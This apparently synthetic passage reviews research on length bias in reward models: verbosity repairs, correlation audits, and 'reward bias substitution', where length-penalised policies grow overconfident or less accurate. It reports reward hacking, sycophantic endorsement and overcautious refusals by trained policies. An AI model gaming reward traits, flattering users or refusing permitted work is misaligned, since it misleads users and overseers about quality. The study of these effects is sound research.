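| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 to −3.1 |
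| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 to −6.4 |

The repair closed about three quarters of the gap in three of the newer models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise solutions. This is good evidence that a penalty along the verbosity direction, not just noise, caused most of their additional errors when the correct solution was verbose. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

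In a separate analysis, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using the Llama-based Skywork model's activations, removed the direction it found, and trained another. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, fell from 0.999 for the first classifier to 0.587 for the second. One direction therefore holds most of the model's linear information about verbosity, yet most of the accuracy gap remained after the repair. The rest of the gap may come from something else, such as mistakes in the rewrites or the difficulty of checking a long solution.

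The DeBERTa model shows the limits of any such repair. It lost almost all of its bias, but it also lost its high accuracy on verbose solutions, and the resulting model could not judge these problems at all.

### Effects on general accuracy

The researchers then checked whether the repair had damaged the models' judgement, using RewardBench 2. This benchmark has six domains, including factuality, safety and instruction following, and most questions ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Mean accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. (The individual figures are 5 to 9 points higher than those that Malik and colleagues publish for the newer models, probably because they average over prompts instead of domains.)

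*One Bias After Another* calls this result non-inferior, meaning that any true loss is very likely below 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The two larger Skywork models lost nothing, the smallest lost 0.8 points, and the AllenAI model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The DeBERTa model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, both close to chance.

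The repair also narrowed the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers, by 2% to 11% in the newer models. The paper presents this as a sign that the repair removed spurious differences, but it could equally mean that some useful information was lost. Among the newer models, the AllenAI model had both the largest drop in the gap, from 2.81 to 2.49 points, and the largest drop in accuracy, as would be expected if the repair removed useful information.

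### Correlations that disagree

The researchers also measured the correlation between length and reward in three ways. The RewardBench 2 figures are pooled over all prompts. For the other two, they calculated the correlation separately for each prompt, using 64 answers that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to it. Each cell gives the correlation before and after the repair.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within-prompt | GSM8K, within-prompt |
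|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 to 0.067 | 0.168 to 0.005 | 0.297 to −0.005 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.267 to 0.305 | 0.134 to 0.087 | 0.022 to −0.007 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 to 0.496 | 0.088 to 0.041 | −0.024 to −0.013 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.296 to 0.305 | 0.065 to 0.032 | −0.005 to −0.008 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.369 to 0.441 | −0.061 to −0.011 | 0.030 to 0.001 |

Every newer model has a positive pooled correlation, including those that the padding test identifies as biased against length. The test suggests that the Llama-based Skywork model is biased against long answers, but an auditor who looked only at its pooled correlation of 0.267 in the first column would conclude that it still needs a correction against them.

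Pooling may explain part of the conflict but not all of it, because this model also has a positive correlation of 0.134 within AlpacaEval prompts. It seems to give somewhat higher scores to longer answers on open-ended requests, where the extra text may be useful, and lower scores to padded mathematical solutions. Neither finding describes how the model treats length in general.

Even on GSM8K, the newer models' rewards are almost uncorrelated with length across ordinary answers to the same problem (correlations between −0.024 and 0.030). A penalty that is clear when a rewrite nearly triples an answer's length may have little effect on the smaller differences in length that occur naturally. Zero correlation may also be the wrong target, because a perfect reward model would have a negative correlation if wrong solutions are longer on average.

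The direction that the repair removes also depends on the examples used to find it. For RewardBench 2, the researchers used the padded mathematics solutions, and the repair raised the correlation for every newer model. For AlpacaEval, they compared the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, and the repair lowered the correlation for all three Skywork models. A developer who applies a length correction to one of these models could therefore push its scores in either direction, depending on the examples used. The AlpacaEval version also loses the main advantage of the original method, because the longest answers to an open-ended prompt may contain more content than the shortest.

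### Selecting the best of 64 answers

Averaged over the five models, the absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The larger Qwen-based model moved slightly away from zero on GSM8K, although the paper reports that all five models moved towards it. Most of the fall in the GSM8K average comes from the DeBERTa model, without which the average starts at only 0.020.

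The same is true of accuracy. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to 807 GSM8K problems, the repair raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, whereas the calibration of Huang and colleagues lowered it to 61.2%. The DeBERTa model improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, which accounts for the whole gain. The four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after the repair, so their penalty on verbose solutions apparently did no measurable harm here.

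On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the answers each repaired model selected with those the original model selected. After adjustment for length, the repaired DeBERTa model won 54.4% of comparisons and the Skywork models won 51.5% to 51.8%. The repaired AllenAI model won 46.2%, significantly less than half, although it was the clearest candidate for removing a length penalty. It was the only model with a negative correlation on these prompts. Either some of that penalty was justified, or the direction contained something useful besides length.

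Selecting among finished answers is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not train any policies. During training, a policy can gradually change how it writes in ways that raise its reward, and if every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a small penalty on verbosity into full-sized advantages. The RewardBench 2 scores are little help in predicting the results of such training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results when selecting the best of 16 answers. With PPO, however, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

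### What a mathematics test can settle

The test uses school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, so a reward model that ranks a wrong solution above a wordy correct one has clearly made a mistake. The test doesn't measure how much a reward model should favour or penalise length when both answers are acceptable. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing.

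AlpacaEval doesn't fill that gap, because its length-adjusted win rate already depends on a statistical model of how much length should count.

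## When controlling length shifts the problem to another trait

A length correction can shorten answers but still leave a worse policy if the policy starts to exploit another trait that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their main example, a policy trained with a length penalty wrote shorter answers but was less accurate and more overconfident.

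### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from the Llama-based Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length:

R(x, y) − λ · L / 100

L is the number of tokens, and λ was 0, 4 or 8. Training ran for 600 steps at each value of λ, with four random seeds. The trained policies then answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and general-knowledge questions with free-form answers from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

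| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

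Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and all three measures of confidence were statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clearly significant. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no consistent trend.

In the control runs with λ = 0, reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they had started, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

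Calling the policy "overconfident" is correct but could mislead, because its accuracy fell much more than its confidence rose. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and higher confidence for only four.

It isn't clear why accuracy fell so far. TriviaQA answers are usually a few words long, so a policy shouldn't need many tokens to get them right. The penalised policies may have refused to answer more often, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with a reference answer. But that grader would mark a refusal as wrong, so more refusals could still have lowered accuracy. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA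 accuracy at λ = 8.

### Was the penalty too strong?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 4-point lead has a 98% chance of winning a comparison, and one with an 8-point lead has a 99.97% chance. With λ = 8, being 100 tokens shorter therefore raises a response's reward as much as being almost certainly the better answer.

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to correct. The penalty with λ = 4 brought answers back to roughly their original length, and the loss of accuracy was within the margin of error. Clear harm appeared only with λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that overshoots than about one that only cancels a bias.

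GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can amplify a length penalty, but it's not clear whether the researchers used it. They state only that they ran the GRPO implementation in TRL, an open-source training library, with four answers per prompt. If they did divide, the penalty grew only in groups whose rewards had a standard deviation below 1. With λ = 8, a standard deviation of 40 tokens in length would by itself give the rewards a standard deviation of 3.2. Division would usually shrink a penalty of that size, and would amplify it only when the four answers had similar lengths and similar scores.

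The division could also have weakened the reward model's influence, because a larger penalty makes up more of the standardised reward, but that would not explain the lower accuracy. Training on the reward model's scores alone had not raised TriviaQA accuracy, so weakening their influence should have left it near 56%.

### A worked example with length and confidence

Lamparth and colleagues expected controlling length to affect confidence because of earlier findings about reward models and uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score the same answer higher when it states a higher confidence. *One Bias After Another* also reports a bias towards overconfidence in current reward models. Language models can write longer answers when they are unsure because they add qualifications. A length penalty discourages those qualifications, and the reward model may then score the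 more confident answer higher.

A simple model shows how this could work, using the same formula for the best policy as DPO. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of several features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Training then shifts the mean of feature j by

(1/β) · Σ_k ρ_jk · w_k

where w_k is the reward's weight on feature k, and ρ_jk is the correlation between features j and k in the starting policy's answers.

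Let the reward be length + confidence + accuracy, with β = 1. In the starting policy's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confidence and +0.3 with accuracy, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The table shows how far training moves each mean, in standard deviations, before and after a developer removes length from the reward.

| Reward | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
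| Length + confidence + accuracy | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Confidence + accuracy | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The correction makes the trained policy more confident than it would otherwise have been. Longer answers tend to be less confident in this example, so the reward for length had also been keeping confidence down. Testing the correction on a fixed set of answers doesn't reveal this side effect, because the weight on length drops to zero and the weights on confidence and accuracy stay at 1.

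In general, removing a weight a on length changes mean confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. The correction therefore raises confidence only if longer answers tend to be less confident, and lowers it if they tend to be more confident.

The example also shows that accuracy can fall without a rise in confidence causing it. Accuracy falls from +1.3 to +1.0 because longer answers were more often accurate, and it would fall by the same amount if confidence were unrelated to length. The training experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because it shows that confidence rose and accuracy fell, but not that exploiting confidence made the policy less accurate.

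Accuracy in this example also stays above its starting value of zero. To push it below the starting value, as happened on TriviaQA, the penalty would have to be more than four times the original reward for length. This again suggests that λ = 8 did more than remove a bias.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence. They suggest comparing scores with stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, while controlling for length. Repeating the training with a reward model that ignores confidence would also be useful. If accuracy still fell, shortening the answers would be the more likely cause.

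### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check for changes in the true reward, meaning the quality the developer cares about, and in the average of any other spurious trait.

| Other spurious traits | True reward rises | True reward stays the same | True reward falls |
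|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Success | No effect | Overcorrection |
| Changed | Contaminated success | Neutral substitution | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the policy improves overall but another bias also shifts. This is the outcome developers are most likely to mistake for a clean success.

The researchers classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other trait. If nobody had measured confidence, it would have looked like overcorrection.

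One problem with these definitions is that they count a change in either direction. If removing a length bonus also made the policy less overconfident, but accuracy fell for another reason, the result would still count as harmful substitution in the table, even though most people wouldn't describe it as one bias replacing another.

### What a fixed test set can't show

Developers usually test a length correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring whether the reward model still picks the better answer and whether its scores still track length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if they include the true reward of every answer.

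Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set, but four starting policies. The reward is again length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but in the starting policies' answers they have these correlations:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Outcome after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
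| +0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | Slightly positive | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four rows because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same. The outcomes differ because length correlates with different traits in each policy's starting answers. In the substitution row, length and confidence are positively correlated, so the correction lowers confidence. Changing that correlation to −0.5 makes confidence rise and leaves the rest of the proof intact.

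The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site says the outcomes "produce identical observables", while the full paper more accurately says they "can". Fixed tests do carry some information about training. Wen and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and found that accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

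Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by the changes in true reward and in other traits, but developers can use the result to decide what to measure.

Both results depend on several assumptions:

- The rewards and the measured traits have finite limits.
- No trait is completely determined by the others. This can fail for a trait such as the number of exclamation marks, because a very short answer has no room for many of them.
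- Training reaches the best policy for its reward and KL penalty.
- The developer has decided which traits are spurious and can measure the true reward. Neither follows from preference data alone.
- A change in a trait shows up in its average. A policy that became overconfident on half the questions and underconfident on the rest could appear unchanged.

The proof about fixed tests also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

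The choice of test set can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that rises faster as answers get longer, so the average effect of length depends on the answers in the test set. Removing the effect estimated from typical answers led to harmful substitution. The effect estimated from much shorter answers was negative, and removing it led to contaminated success. Both cases used the same starting policy and original reward model.

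### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections, the calibration of Huang and colleagues and the verbosity repair from *One Bias After Another*, on the five reward models used in that paper. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers.

Calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations that remained and the quality of the selected answers. The length-adjusted win rate compares answers chosen with and without calibration.

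| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.015 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.146 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.112 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.134 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.074 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

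The win rate was significantly below 50% for two reward models, and the AllenAI model also lost 3.6 points of accuracy on mathematics. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would still have called all five corrections successful.

The within-prompt correlation was not a reliable guide either. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest dependence on length within AlpacaEval prompts, but it also had the highest win rate. This supports checking the selected answers directly instead of looking for a better correlation.

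These tests show that a correction can pass an audit and then fail, but they don't show that another bias replaced the length bias, because the researchers measured no other traits. The researchers also used only one strength setting for the calibration. Huang and colleagues found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench, and a different setting might have suited some of these models better.

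The verbosity repair did better, with four gains on AlpacaEval. However, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful. By their own standard, even these four gains could be contaminated successes.

### Shorter answers and sycophancy

Sycophancy, like confidence, may be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer endorsing the poster's behaviour was probably sycophantic.

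Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. If this pattern holds among the answers a policy samples during training, a length penalty could make the policy more sycophantic.

The link between length and sycophancy depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable relation to the length of their full answers. *The Granularity Gap* found the opposite link in Gemini models, a small positive correlation between length and sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave up a correct answer when a user objected, although that is different from endorsing bad behaviour.

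Shortening answers may increase or decrease sycophancy, so a developer has to measure the effect for the policy in question.

### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify a success under the review's definition.

Five of the 30 show the true reward falling in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from the tests on the five reward models. Another 12 report that the trained policy or the selected answers improved, but do not check a stated list of other spurious traits. The remaining 13 do not measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length correction could plausibly affect.

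The survey found that readers can't tell whether the 30 methods also introduced other biases, not that the methods failed. The standard is new and demanding, and a paper that showed better answers at the same length could still have found a useful method.

The survey discusses length balancing using experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues consider the results consistent with overcorrection, but they can't rule out harmful substitution because neither study measured other traits or tried weaker corrections.

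That classification fits Bu and colleagues' balanced policy, which lost more comparisons than it won, but not Singhal and colleagues' balanced policy on Stack, which beat standard PPO. The effect of balancing seems to depend on the dataset.

Lamparth and colleagues also think the Skywork models' lower accuracy on wordy solutions is probably overcorrection. They too attribute it to length curation, though that cause is doubtful.

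### Could length-balanced pairs have the same effect?

The main limitation for anyone who balances preference pairs is that the GRPO experiment used an explicit length penalty and left the reward model unchanged. Training a reward model on length-controlled pairs could change how it scores confidence, detail or tone, which might make substitution weaker or stronger.

Going by the algebra, the same mechanism could still apply. Suppose annotators compare 500 pairs, and the shorter answer is more confident in 400 of them. The longer answer wins 300 of the 500 pairs, so balancing discards 100 of those wins at random.

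| Type of pair | Longer answer wins before balancing | Longer answer wins after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer is more confident | 220 of 400 (55%) | 147 of 327 (45%) |
| Longer answer is more confident | 80 of 100 (80%) | 53 of 73 (73%) |

A reward model that gives one bonus to the longer answer and another to the more confident answer fits the original data best with bonuses of 0.79 for length and 0.59 for confidence. Balancing the data lowers the best length bonus to 0.39 and leaves the confidence bonus at 0.59. A length penalty would likewise lower the reward for length without changing the reward for confidence. If the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, its confidence should then rise.

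However, how much balancing lowers the length bonus depends on the imbalance in the data. In this example, it removes about half of the bonus, whereas a developer can set a penalty to any size, such as λ = 8. Balancing should therefore be less likely to cause damage as severe as in the GRPO experiment, unless it leaves the reward model too little data to learn about quality.

A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same preference data, one with length balancing and one without, and then use each to train a policy. Comparing the two policies' accuracy, confidence and sycophancy would show whether balancing leads a policy to substitute another trait for length. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues measured confidence or sycophancy in their policies.

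### Evidence from other length penalties

Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support. They trained three language models using PPO with a fixed length penalty and a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the researchers found that the answers had become overcautious, with too many refusals. This suggests that a length penalty can leave other kinds of reward hacking in place. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that the evidence for refusals is qualitative and lacks a comparison with an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused them.

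A separate set of experiments had milder results. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author used GRPO with a length penalty to train reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on mathematics. The models' reasoning became more faithful on a test in which the questions contain hints, although the pair had expected it to leave out important information. The researchers also found examples of laziness and shortcuts, but considered none of them very concerning.

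These experiments do not contradict Lamparth and colleagues' result, because they used different tasks and measured different traits. Mathematics also has answers that a program can check. When the reward depends on that check instead of a reward model's score, confident wording can't earn extra reward.

### Measuring the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a length correction use it to train a policy, or at least to select among sampled answers, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should include length, confidence, sycophancy, and accuracy or another measure of true quality. They also recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can affect each differently.

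Reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the length correction helps to explain a bad result, because a change in scale alters the effective KL coefficient.

The other is to apply only part of the correction, for example a quarter, a half and three quarters. If a partial correction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction makes the policy worse, the correction is probably removing something useful, and weakening it won't solve the problem. The GRPO experiment comes close to such a test. Halving the penalty from λ = 8 to λ = 4 avoided most of the loss of accuracy, but accuracy was still no better than with no penalty.

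Measuring several traits takes more work than running a benchmark on a reward model, and it only detects changes in the traits measured. An independent audit of the same Skywork model found that it rewarded invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A test of length, confidence and sycophancy would not detect either one.
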